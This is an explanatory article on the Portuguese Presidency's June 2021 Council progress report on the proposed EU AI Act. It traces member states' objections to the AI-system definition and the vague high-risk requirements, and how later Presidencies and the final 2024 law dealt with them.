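# The Portuguese Presidency's June 2021 progress report on the EU AI Act

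## What the report was and how it came about

On 18 June 2021 Portugal, which then held the Presidency of the Council of the European Union, issued a five-page progress report on the proposed Artificial Intelligence Act. In the Council, the governments of the 27 member states negotiate EU laws, which they adopt jointly with the European Parliament. The European Commission, which drafts these laws, had proposed the Act eight weeks earlier, and the report was the Council's first written account of how national governments were responding to it. The report is numbered 9674/21 and listed as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the same title as the bill.

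Portugal's June 2021 report singled out the definition of an AI system and the vagueness of the requirements for high-risk systems as difficulties. It was a progress report, written when national officials had examined little of the bill, and both facts affect how much can be concluded from its findings.

### How the Council handles a proposal

Member states take turns holding the Presidency for six months each. The Presidency plans and runs most Council meetings and suggests compromises. According to the handbook the Council's secretariat writes for incoming Presidencies, it must stay neutral and favour neither its own preferences nor those of another state (Council of the EU, 2018). Häge (2019) warns in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that member states have over time given the Presidency powers to control the agenda and broker deals, which it could use for its own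 ends. Choosing which complaints to include in a progress report is a small power of the same kind.

A proposal starts in a working party, where national officials go through it article by article. The AI Act went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (the telecom working party). Officials don't vote there, though the chair may take an informal poll. They send what they cannot settle to the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper), where the member states' ambassadors in Brussels prepare the ministers' meetings. Coreper has two formations, and digital laws go to Coreper I, made up of the deputy permanent representatives, who also have ambassadorial status. Williams (2024), who spent three years as the United Kingdom's last member of Coreper I, explains this in *The Politics and Practices of COREPER I* and puts its load at around 200 open files at any one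 time. The telecommunications ministers sit above Coreper. Most Coreper I files need a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

In a progress report, the Presidency tells the level above the working party where the talks stand and leaves the next Presidency a list of problems to start from. The report does not redraft the proposal or set the Council's position. After a round of working party talks, the Presidency usually redrafts the proposal in a compromise text, to bring the delegations (the member states' representatives) closer together. Once the Council has a version it can support, it adopts a general approach, which is its agreed position for negotiating with the Parliament.

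Presidencies often state these limits in their reports. Portugal's May 2021 report on a cybersecurity law, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), opens by saying that the Presidency alone is responsible for the contents and that member states may raise further points. The Council of the EU's *CAP reform* (2012), a report on farm policy, states more bluntly that it cannot be considered "in any sense as binding on the delegations" and that it gives only the Presidency's best estimate of the balance of opinion in the Council. Portugal's AI report contains no such statement, but the same limits apply to it.

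### What the Commission had proposed

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. It wanted one set of rules for all AI systems sold or used in the EU, and its legal basis was the treaty articles on data protection and the internal market. The bill defined an AI system partly through a list of programming techniques in Annex I and sorted systems by risk. A Commission official, Orssich (2021), explained the scheme in slides that June. A few uses, such as social scoring, would be illegal. High-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, could go on the market only if they passed a conformity assessment and met the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which covered matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. Annex III listed the uses that made a system high-risk. Systems such as bots that people might mistake for a human would be subject to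 disclosure rules, and all other systems would face no restrictions.

### Five meetings and a workshop

The telecom working party discussed the bill five times during Portugal's presidency. On 22 April, the day after the Commission adopted the proposal, it gave the working party a general presentation of the bill and a brief overview of its revised Coordinated Plan on AI. The Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2021) listed only "doc. to follow" for the item because the text was so new. On 6 May the working party examined the impact assessment, the Commission's study of the policy options behind the bill. Portugal reported that delegations generally supported the assessment's methods and criteria, as well as the bill's aim.

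That left three meetings for the articles themselves. On 20 May the Commission began on Articles 8 to 15, which the Council of the EU's notice for that day called "the five requirements for high risk AI systems". The Council's notice for 28 May listed Articles 11 to 15 again, so one meeting had not been enough. Article 52, on transparency duties for certain systems, and Article 69, on voluntary codes of conduct, came next. The definition of an AI system came up only on 9 June, together with the definitions of "provider" and "user" and the first paragraph of Article 2, on scope.

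In all, the Commission had taken the delegations through twelve of the bill's 85 articles, two of them only in part. All five agendas also included at least one other file, usually the Data Governance Act or the rules on mobile roaming. By contrast, the Council's cyber working party had held 17 meetings on the cybersecurity law by mid-May and had read all of it, including the recitals. But that law had been proposed in December 2020, while the AI Act reached the Council with ten weeks of Portugal's term left. Ålander, Fernandes and Pina (2021), in *Small steps amid a pandemic*, judged digital policy the weakest field of the Portuguese Presidency, but the slow progress on the AI Act was mostly due to the short time available.

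Between the last two meetings, on 8 June, Portugal and the Commission held a workshop for the member states on the bill's main design choices. It had three blocks:

- **The regulatory approach.** The Commission explained why it wanted one horizontal law for all sectors and why it relied on the internal market as a legal basis. It also covered the risk-based and "future-proof" design, and the bill's place in the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model for product legislation.
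- **Other EU law.** This block dealt with the General Data Protection Regulation, the Law Enforcement Directive, fundamental rights law, product liability and the Cybersecurity Act, and with two bills still under negotiation, the Data Governance Act and the Digital Services Act.
- **Requirements and standards.** Here the subject was how European technical standards come about, what the Commission planned to do about them for AI, and how they relate to the legal requirements.

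The same day, in a separate Council meeting, justice and home affairs ministers exchanged views on the bill's effect on policing. The Commission had already presented the bill to their internal security committee on 19 May, and the Council's secretariat passed the slides, *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Sioli, 2021), on to the telecom delegations.

### What Portugal wrote

The report has four parts. The first is an introduction that covers the bill's aims and its progress elsewhere. The Parliament had given the bill to its Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection, with the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei as rapporteur, but the committee had not yet adopted a report. The Council had not yet consulted the EU's two advisory committees, one for economic and social interests and one for the regions, because the translations of the bill had arrived late. The second part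 is the record of meetings.

The third part, "Main issues", takes up a little over a page. Portugal found "general support" among member states for the bill's objectives and, in the parts already debated, for its approach. But discussions were "still at a very early stage", delegations had sent in "only very limited written input", and most had stressed that they would need time to form national positions on such a technical and wide-ranging bill. The general support therefore came mostly from officials whose governments had not yet made up their minds, and it is best read as an absence of objections to the basic design.

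The report then covers two "potentially more complex issues", the definition and scope, and the high-risk requirements. For each, Portugal summarised delegations' comments and put the Commission's reply in a footnote. Delegations had discussed the definition in detail on 9 June, nine days before the date of the report, so the complaint that the definition might be too broad was a first reaction.

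In a footnote to the sentence that introduces both issues, Portugal reserved "the remaining parts" of the proposal, those that the Commission had not yet presented or the working party had not yet discussed in detail. These were most of the bill, including the prohibited practices, the list of high-risk uses, the duties of providers and users, and governance. The Commission presented some of them only in the autumn, with standards and conformity assessment on 12 October 2021 and governance on 26 October, according to slides that the civil liberties group Statewatch obtained from the Council and published in *Justice sector and high-risk systems*. Where the June report omits any of these subjects, that is therefore no sign that governments were content with them.

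The fourth part is a single sentence inviting Coreper to take note.

### "Some", "many" and "one delegation"

Portugal did not name the member states whose views it reported. "Some delegations" thought the definition of an AI system might be too broad, and "several" wanted a workshop on it with Commission and national experts. "One delegation" asked whether there was a precedent for putting part of a definition in an annex that the Commission could update. "Many delegations" found the high-risk requirements slightly vague.

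The only exact number here is "one". A reader can fairly infer that more governments had commented on the requirements than on the definition, at least as the chair heard it, but not how many more, because the adjectives aren't based on a vote. They also don't show which governments spoke. Because the voting rule counts population as well as states, "some" could mean a few small countries with little power to block anything or a group including Germany and France. Nor do the adjectives show the views of the delegations that didn't speak, most of which were still working out a position.

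Presidencies can be more exact. In the cybersecurity report, Portugal recorded that three member states were interested in a written opinion from the Council's lawyers. This kind of vagueness had been criticised before. In February 2018 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, found the Council guilty of it for failing to record systematically which member states took which positions on draft laws. The Ombudsman also criticised the Council for marking too many papers "LIMITE", meaning not for circulation, a mark that appears on every page of document 9674/21.

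### Who received it

The report went only to Coreper. Portugal mentioned in it that the file would later go to the telecommunications ministers. Those ministers had already met on 4 June, two weeks before the date on the report and five days before the working party reached the definition. At that meeting they took stock of two other bills, the Data Governance Act and the cybersecurity law. The Council of the EU's meeting page, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 4 June 2021* (2021), records that the Commission provided information on the AI Act under "any other business". Under the Council's rules, an item of that kind cannot lead to a discussion or a decision.

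The cover sheets also support this. Portugal addressed the cybersecurity report to "Permanent Representatives Committee/Council" but the AI report only to the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper). This is not irregular. A more recent paper of the Council of the EU shows that Denmark wrote a progress report on part of the next EU budget in late 2025 to inform Coreper.

Coreper I dealt with the report on 23 June 2021. The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda* (2021) listed it for discussion, separate from the items the deputies approve without debate. Yet the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2021) records only that the Committee "took note of the progress report presented by the Presidency". It mentions no exchange of views or guidance for further work, though it records both for the next item, on social security. By taking note, the deputies acknowledged receiving the report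 without committing themselves to Portugal's reading of the talks. At the same meeting they approved, without debate, a decision to consult another institution or body on the proposed AI Act.

### What followed

Slovenia took over the Presidency on 1 July 2021. Most of the 2021 dates below come from the Slovenian progress report (Council of the EU, document 13802/1/21), which went to ministers as well as to Coreper. That report dates the ministers' video conference to 15 October, but the Council's page for the meeting, *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021), gives 14 October, which is more likely to be right. The dates of the general approach and the political agreement come from *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides by André, a Commission official.

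- **6 July to 16 November 2021:** eight working party meetings under Slovenia (6 July; 7 and 21 September; 5, 12 and 26 October; 9 and 16 November).
- **15 July to 7 October 2021:** five online workshops (15 July, 31 August, 20 and 27 September, 7 October), and a sixth on justice and home affairs on 30 September.
- **5 October 2021:** Slovenia's request for written comments on the first 29 articles, to which 18 member states replied.
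- **14 October 2021:** the telecommunications ministers' first in-depth debate on the bill, by video conference.
- **22 November 2021:** the Slovenian progress report.
- **29 November 2021:** Slovenia's partial compromise text.
- **January to June 2022:** compromise texts of the French Presidency.
- **July to November 2022:** compromise texts of the Czech Presidency.
- **6 December 2022:** the Council's general approach.
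- **6 to 8 December 2023:** the final round of negotiations with the Parliament, ending in political agreement.
- **13 June 2024:** signature of the AI Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force from 1 August 2024.

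## The definition of an AI system

The AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, and it is not obvious which systems should. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, asks whether the definition should include software that recommends which applicants a university should admit, or a music app that suggests songs.

The Commission proposed a definition in two parts. Under Article 3(1), an AI system was software that could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Almost any useful program does that, so most of the narrowing had to come from the second part: the developer had to have used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three groups:

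- (a) machine learning, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and inference engines, which draw conclusions from a store of coded knowledge;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

A benefits office might run two programs. One is a calculator that applies fixed rules written by officials, such as paying a certain sum to a household with two children and an income below a certain threshold. The other is a linear regression, a formula fitted to past cases, that estimates how much the office has overpaid a claimant. The regression was an AI system under the 2021 proposal because it is a statistical approach. Read literally, the definition also covered the calculator. Although the calculator learns nothing and has no inference engine, its rules are a form of logic, and Annex I did not specify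 how much logic made an approach "logic-based". Annex III listed access to public benefits as a high-risk area, so both programs might have had to meet the full high-risk requirements.

The complaint in the June 2021 Council of the EU report arose from a concern that the definition could include "more traditional software systems" and so apply the Act where that would be disproportionate. Portugal gave no example of such software and no alternative wording.

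### Which states thought it too broad

The states' names and examples appear in written comments that Slovenia requested in the autumn. The Council's secretariat collected the replies of 17 states in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table dated 18 November 2021. The table was compiled five months after the June report, so it cannot show who spoke at the working party on 9 June. It is also incomplete, because Germany is not among the 17 states and the secretariat removed some passages before it released the document in January 2022. Judging by the order of the entries, the passages removed at Article 3(1) are probably the comments of Bulgaria and Italy.

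Even so, at least eleven of the 17 wanted a narrower definition or a shorter Annex I. Austria wrote that the listed techniques would "classify almost any modern software code as an AI application". Estonia thought the definition covered every product based on data analytics and much that people consider "just IT". It wanted to limit the definition to the more complicated uses of machine learning. Slovakia asked for a practical example of a true AI system that used only the statistical techniques in group (c), because it doubted that one existed. The Netherlands was more worried that the combination of a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broad high-risk areas could burden small companies whose algorithms posed minimal risk.

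Czechia and Poland made the most specific proposals. Czechia wanted to exclude "simple" information systems that run on fixed algorithms written by people, as well as statistical methods such as linear regression. These exclusions would have left both of the benefits office's programs outside the Act. Poland also wanted to exclude statistical techniques, because it considered them part of data science rather than AI, but it warned against limiting the definition to software.

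Denmark, Sweden, France, Belgium and Portugal also thought the definition too broad. Denmark asked for a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) leaving out "codified rules", which would have excluded calculators. It also objected that the definition covered common, decades-old statistical systems. France suggested deleting group (b), at least for products already subject to sectoral rules. Belgium pointed out that a randomised controlled trial in medicine uses statistical approaches, though few people would call it AI.

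The complaint was widespread by the autumn, but the states disagreed about the remedy. France suggested deleting group (b), which would have removed the best argument for covering the calculator but would not have changed whether the regression was covered. Spain wanted to keep automated systems that are not AI out of the law, but it also proposed adding a fourth group of techniques, including game theory and negotiation.

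Belgium's main sentence on the definition repeats the June report almost word for word. The table doesn't show whether Belgium made the point in June and Portugal wrote it down, or whether Belgian officials later borrowed Portugal's summary.

### Portugal's circularity argument

Portugal summarised delegations' doubts without taking a side while it held the Presidency. It gave its own opinion on 1 September 2021, two months after its term ended, in comments that the secretariat circulated as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the same title as the later table. Portugal wrote that Annex I covered almost all modern software products, since "at some level all software is logic-based", and that the definition was circular.

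Portugal explained the circularity more fully in a second set of comments, which Statewatch dates to 8 November. A company might want to know whether its program uses a logic-based approach. Annex I is headed "Artificial intelligence techniques and approaches", so the company might conclude that only logic-based approaches to AI count and that ordinary program logic does not. To apply that limit, though, it has to know what AI is, and Article 3(1) defines AI as software developed with the techniques in Annex I, the list the company was trying to interpret. Portugal called the resulting definition "absurdly vague".

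The argument shows that the heading can't be relied on to narrow the list. It doesn't prove that the list had no limits, because a court could have read "logic-based" in light of the examples beside it, such as expert systems. But companies would have had to decide whether to pay for compliance years before a court ruled on what the list covered.

Portugal's proposed solutions also had problems. It suggested keeping only techniques with "some kind of uncertainty on their output", since it saw uncertainty as the main cause of AI risks. That would exclude the calculator, which gives the same household the same sum every time. It is less clear whether it would exclude the regression, because the formula also gives a fixed answer once the office has fitted it, but that answer is an estimate and may be wrong. Portugal also recommended defining AI systems as those that "display intelligent behaviour"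 by analysing their environment and acting with some autonomy to achieve goals. It attributed this definition to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which had advised the Commission, and Austria pointed out that the Commission itself had earlier used nearly the same words. The definition is almost as circular as what Portugal was criticising, because it defines artificial intelligence by intelligent behaviour.

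### Slovenia's three steps

Slovenia rewrote Article 3(1) in its compromise text at the end of November 2021. In the Council of the EU document, an AI system is a system that does three things:

1. It receives "machine and/or human-based data and inputs".
2. It infers how to achieve objectives set by humans, "using learning, reasoning or modelling" carried out with the techniques in Annex I.
3. It generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment.

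Slovenia explained in the cover note that it wanted to exclude "more traditional software systems", the phrase Portugal had used in June. The new requirement is the second step, in which the system infers how to reach its objective. The benefits calculator takes in data and produces a decision, but it does not infer how to reach its objective, because officials have already worked that out and written it down. On the natural reading, then, the definition excludes it. The regression is still covered, since fitting a formula to past cases is a form of modelling and Annex I still included statistics. A lawyer could still argue that applying a rule to a household is "reasoning", and Slovenia's text had no express exclusion to prevent this.

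Slovenia's wording resembles the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Portugal had put forward that definition in its November comments as one of two alternatives, alongside the expert group's. In the OECD's version, a machine-based system uses "machine and/or human-based data and inputs" to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into models, and uses "model inference to formulate options for outcomes". Slovenia's phrase about inputs is identical, and both definitions are based on inference, but only Slovenia tied inference to a list of techniques. Both texts also mention "varying levels of autonomy", though Slovenia put those words in a recital rather than the definition.

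The similarity does not show that Portugal was the source, because the OECD's definition was public, Denmark and Sweden had also cited it, and Portugal had recommended the other option. In its comments, Spain had used the names "learning, reasoning and modelling" for the three groups in Annex I.

Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, saw "lights and shadows" in the Slovenian changes as a whole. In May 2022, France reported in a Council of the EU progress report that some member states still found the definition ambiguous and too broad, without clear enough criteria for telling AI from traditional software.

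### The power to update Annex I

A second dispute concerned who could change the definition later. Article 4 of the proposal let the Commission amend Annex I by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. In June 2021, one delegation asked about precedents. The Commission replied that the law had to keep up with new technology, and gave its proposal on markets in crypto-assets as an example.

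That was a weak precedent, because the crypto-assets text was only a proposal. Czechia said in its autumn comments that the Council had not adopted the approach in that text. Czechia wanted to delete Article 4 and put the whole definition in the articles of the law, where only the Council and the Parliament together could change it.

Other states had a legal objection. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts to "non-essential" elements of a law, and Austria argued that it is difficult to call a list non-essential when it determines which software the law covers. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to give an opinion on the limits of Article 290, and Denmark and Estonia also wanted their view. The Netherlands called the annexes essential elements of the regulation and wanted member states to have more say in amending them.

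Several governments wanted something between full delegation and none. Sweden would have allowed a delegated act only if three years had passed since the last one and a qualified majority of states had asked for it. Spain and Poland preferred implementing acts, on which a committee of national officials usually votes before the Commission can adopt them. Spain said that changes this important should take account of member states' votes.

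Slovenia kept the delegated power but narrowed it. The Commission could add techniques only within the scope of the definition in Article 3(1), and every 24 months it would have to assess whether Annexes I and III needed amending. The first change mattered more, because the Commission could no longer make a program that did not infer anything an AI system by adding to the list. France noted in its May 2022 report that some states still wanted tighter limits.

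### The Czech rethink

As it prepared to take over the Presidency, Czechia asked governments to choose between policy options. It started from France's consolidated text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which had kept Slovenia's "learning", "reasoning" and "modelling". Czechia wrote in the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that "a large number" of member states still thought the definition too broad. France had written "some" a month earlier, and there is no sign that opinion changed that much in between.

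Delegations could return to the Commission's definition, keep the current one, or narrow it to machine learning, with or without knowledge-based approaches. Czechia linked this choice to who could update the list of techniques in Annex I. If states kept a broad definition, they could leave the delegated power as it was or move the list into Article 3, where only new legislation could change it. If they chose a narrow definition, they would delete Annex I and explain the techniques in the law's recitals or in the definition itself. The Commission might then adopt implementing acts to specify the techniques further.

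After the debate on 5 July, Czechia chose the broader of the two narrow definitions. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s powers*, Czechia's July text kept the basic concepts of the OECD definition but limited it to systems built with machine learning and knowledge-based techniques. The text also replaced the delegated power over the definition with implementing acts.

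The Council of the EU adopted the same solution in its general approach of December 2022. Under one of the recitals, a system that uses "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" is not an AI system, which excludes the calculator. Denmark had asked for this kind of exclusion a year earlier, but so many states had complained about simple software that the change can't be attributed to any one government.

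Another recital, however, listed logistic regression among the techniques of machine learning. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and is closely related to linear regression. The recital described learning as "optimizing from data the parameters of the model", which is also how an office fits a linear regression. Czechia had asked, as a member state, for such methods to be excluded, but the text it drafted as Presidency included them. Deleting Annex I therefore removed the list of techniques from the law but left some of the disputed techniques within its scope.

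The general approach's treatment of rules was also a problem, because it still covered expert systems. In these systems, human experts usually write the knowledge base, and an inference engine draws conclusions from it. If the benefits office moved its rules from an ordinary program into an inference engine, its calculator could become an AI system under the Act, even though every household would receive the same sum as before.

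### The case against narrowing

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, and Access Now, a digital rights organisation, were among the civil society groups that argued for a broad definition. They based their case on a system's effects rather than its technique. A family that wrongly loses a benefit suffers the same harm whether the fault lies in a neural network or a badly written rule. A definition based on technique also gives an agency a reason to choose or describe its software so that it stays outside the law.

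Portugal's own comments support this. In the paper where it called the definition too broad, Portugal also asked for the Act's transparency rules to mention automatic decision systems for credit, social benefits and insurance, because these are widespread and have a "considerable impact in people's lives". Many such systems apply fixed rules.

The states had two main replies. Portugal argued that a broad definition would force companies to check whether the Act covered ordinary software, even when that software created none of the risks the Commission had in mind. Finland noted that national rules on good governance and transparency already applied to its public authorities, whatever software they used.

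How much the disagreement matters depends on the high-risk list. A broad definition has little effect on a spreadsheet maker if the Act imposes no duties on spreadsheets. It becomes a burden in areas such as benefits and policing, where the Act does impose duties and where mistakes by simple software do the most damage. The states have a reasonable answer for the calculator, since anyone with access to its rules can check whether it has applied them correctly. That answer works less well for a regression, because its weights come from past cases and can carry over whatever was wrong with earlier decisions.

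### The final definition and the 2025 guidelines

The Council and the Parliament agreed on a different wording. Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may, but need not, adapt after deployment. Its objectives may be "explicit or implicit", whereas the Commission's 2021 version required "human-defined" ones. The definition names no techniques and closely follows the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023.

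The techniques moved to recital 12, which lists machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the methods that enable inference. The recital also keeps Slovenia's "learning, reasoning or modelling" and the general approach's exclusion of rules defined solely by people. The calculator therefore remains outside the Act, while the regression seems to fall inside it because it learns from data.

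The legislators also dropped the power to update the definition by delegated or implementing act. In place of that power, Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the definition. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. Annex I of the final law lists EU product legislation rather than techniques.

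The Commission published those guidelines in February 2025, and they reopened the question of whether the regression is an AI system. They exclude some systems that have only a limited capacity to infer. These include systems that speed up or approximate traditional optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression, because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". This is hard to reconcile with recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing. The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. A regression that helps engineers approximate a physical simulation fits it well, but one that estimates overpayments to benefit claimants fits much less well, and the office could argue either way.

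The main amendment since then, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment did not change Article 3(1). Its additions include a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Council of the EU (2026) recorded during the negotiations that both sides wanted a narrow ban that would not capture harmless AI systems. They achieved this by describing the prohibited uses rather than listing techniques.

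## The requirements for high-risk systems and the standards behind them

The high-risk requirements that "many delegations" found "slightly vague" were in Articles 8 to 15 of the proposal. Article 8 set a general duty to comply with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The duties fell mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The table pairs each article with a question that a member state raised in written comments later in 2021. The questions come from two Council of the EU documents, Portugal's September paper and the autumn table of states' comments.

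| Article | What the provider had to do | What a member state asked |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks over the system's whole life | When is the remaining risk "acceptable"? (Portugal) |
| 10 | Use good training and test data | What are "appropriate" statistical properties? (Portugal) |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale | Who will check and enforce this? (Czechia) |
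| 12 | Build in automatic logs | What must the logs contain? (Denmark) |
| 13 | Make the output understandable and supply instructions | What counts as "sufficiently transparent"? (Portugal) |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Is the overseer the user or someone independent? (Portugal) |
| 15 | Reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Is 70% accuracy appropriate, or 90%? (Portugal) |

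### How laws and standards divide the work

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The Commission wrote the articles in the style of the New Legislative Framework, under which a law states the result a product must achieve and technical standards describe how to achieve it. EU toy safety law, for instance, requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale, and a European standard describes the small cylinder testers use to measure the parts.

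For the AI Act, the process has four steps:

1. The Commission asks for a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
2. Experts in their joint committee on AI draft it, and the national bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, as it explains in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.

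A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its system meets the legal requirement the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to demonstrate that the method satisfies the law. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption.

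### The complaint and the Commission's reply

In its June 2021 report, the Portuguese Presidency wrote that the requirements "may need to be better defined" and that businesses would need practical guidance. Its two examples were the quality and suitability of data and the type and degree of transparency owed to users. The Commission replied that the drafting matched other New Legislative Framework laws and that standards would "operationalize the requirements and facilitate compliance". Delegations still wanted to discuss how the requirements and standards would fit together, which had been one subject of the 8 June workshop.

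The Commission described correctly how EU product law works, but its answer depended on the standards being ready before the duties applied. Denmark saw this problem in the autumn and wanted the Act to require that guidance and standards be available before the law took effect. Belgium warned that several requirements were still "topics of active research", so there might be no settled methods to put into a standard in time.

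Portugal's June 2021 report treated vagueness as a burden on business. In its own comments that September, Portugal added that vagueness could also help companies too much. It said that repeated use of the word "appropriate" could give suppliers "an inadvisable discretion", since they would judge for themselves whether their systems were transparent enough. This could happen because the proposal let providers of most systems listed in Annex III carry out their own conformity assessment.

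Slovakia noted that private entities write the standards and argued that the protection of health and fundamental rights should not be reduced to technical standards where that was not feasible or adequate. Engineers can measure whether a toy part fits into a cylinder, but it is much harder for them to settle how many more mistakes a recruitment system may make about women than about men, because that is partly a political question. Sweden objected to the whole approach and wanted Articles 8 to 15 "reviewed and re-made" so that the law would define what was illegal instead of how companies should organise their work.

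### Slovenia repeats the passage

Slovenia copied Portugal's passage into its own Council of the EU progress report of 22 November 2021, with small edits. It wrote that the requirements "should be" better defined, no longer called the relationship with standards a "key" topic, and removed the mention of the workshop. The opening words, "many delegations", also came from Portugal's report, so they are not evidence of a new count of delegations.

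Other evidence suggests that the complaint persisted. Telecommunications ministers had asked in October for precise and technically feasible requirements, and the states' written comments contain many requests for definitions. Belgium's comment on Article 8 repeats the June report's sentence almost word for word, and its comment on the definition had done the same with another of the report's sentences. Portugal had attributed one of these sentences to "some" delegations and the other to "many", so Belgium probably borrowed from the report rather than Portugal taking both from Belgium.

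Slovenia also raised a new objection, that some of the requirements were too strict. Its example was the rule that data sets be free of errors and complete, which it called "almost impossible to meet in most scenarios". Clearer drafting would not have solved this problem, because "free of errors" is already clear. Nor would a good standard, because a standard cannot relax a legal requirement.

Slovenia did not rewrite the requirements. In its Council compromise text a week later, it explained that it had not covered Articles 8 to 22 "due to time constraints". It changed Article 13 only where changes to earlier articles made that necessary. The first redraft was therefore left to France, which held the next Presidency.

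### "Free of errors and complete"

Article 10(3) of the proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Developers use training data to teach a model, validation data to tune it and testing data to check the result.

Portugal gave a medical example to show why this could backfire. Suppose a company trains software to help a hospital diagnose patients from their own descriptions of their symptoms. Some patients will have misjudged how bad the pain was or forgotten when it began. The company can't correct these records, because nobody wrote down the true answer. Even if it could, correcting them might do harm, because patients in the hospital will make the same kinds of mistakes, and a model trained only on accurate descriptions may perform badly on theirs. Portugal concluded that training on such errors could be "helpful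 and even preferable".

Portugal also argued that no data set is ever complete, because a company can always collect more data. Even perfect data, it added, does not guarantee fair results, because accurate and representative records can still reflect an unfair society. Portugal therefore preferred requirements about outcomes, such as a similar quality of service for the different groups of people a system affects.

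Ten states commented on Article 10(3) in the published parts of the autumn table, and nine of them thought it too strict. They offered several ways to soften it:

- Czechia and Belgium wanted to require "reliable" data instead.
- Finland and Sweden proposed adding "sufficiently". Sweden noted that developers may need "dirty" data to build systems that detect hate speech.
- Spain suggested "fairly free of errors and fairly complete".
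- Denmark and Estonia wanted to judge the data against the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.
- Portugal and Slovakia called the rule unrealistic, or potentially so, and asked for changes without settling on a replacement.

Austria went the other way and wanted to add that data must be up to date, diverse and inclusive.

According to Czechia, the Commission had already explained at the workshops that providers did not have to ensure error-free data "100%" and that Article 10 had to be read together with Article 8, which took account of a system's purpose. Czechia replied that nobody could tell from the text that "no errors" meant "no relevant errors", and asked for the explanation to go into a recital. The request was sensible, because a company accused of breaking the law could not have relied on what an official had said at a workshop.

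On 13 January 2022, France changed the rule in its Council of the EU text so that data had to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. France explained that data sets can never be completely free of errors. The Council kept the new wording in its general approach of December 2022.

The change made the rule achievable, but it did not fully resolve Portugal's example. An error still counted as a defect, which the provider had to remove if it could. If the company found a way to correct the patients' descriptions, it might have had to do so even if that made the software work less well in the hospital.

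The final law comes closer to solving this. Under Article 10(3) as adopted in 2024, data must be "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". The company can now argue that ordinary, imperfect descriptions are the right data for software that will receive the same kind of descriptions. The Parliament had included both of the new phrases in its June 2023 position, but the idea was already in the Commission's original proposal. Recital 44, which was explanatory and not binding, asked for data that were "sufficiently" good in view of the system's purpose, and Sweden cited it in 2021 when it asked for a softer article.

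### What the redrafts left open

France also made other requirements easier to meet. Providers would have to deal only with risks that they could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They could also balance conflicting requirements, such as privacy and fairness. For example, a company may need data on ethnicity to check for discrimination, while privacy law requires it to collect as little data as possible. France had proposed a similar rule as a member state a few months earlier. It also deleted a sentence requiring logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, because standards "are not obligatory". Denmark had pointed out that the sentence would have made them obligatory.

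These changes mostly concerned how strict the requirements were. Much of the vague wording survived, and the final Act still requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and "sufficiently transparent" operation. A single accuracy figure in the law would have made little sense, because a level acceptable for sorting job applications could be dangerous in a hospital. But with the general wording, companies still needed the practical guidance delegations had asked for in June 2021.

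Spain had wanted a clear mandate for such guidance, because small companies would otherwise have to hire expensive consultants. In its May 2022 progress report, France told the Council of the EU that it had added a duty for the Commission to issue guidance, including on the high-risk requirements. That duty is now in Article 96. The Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for separate guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

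### The late standards

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission did not request the standards for high-risk systems from CEN and CENELEC until May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

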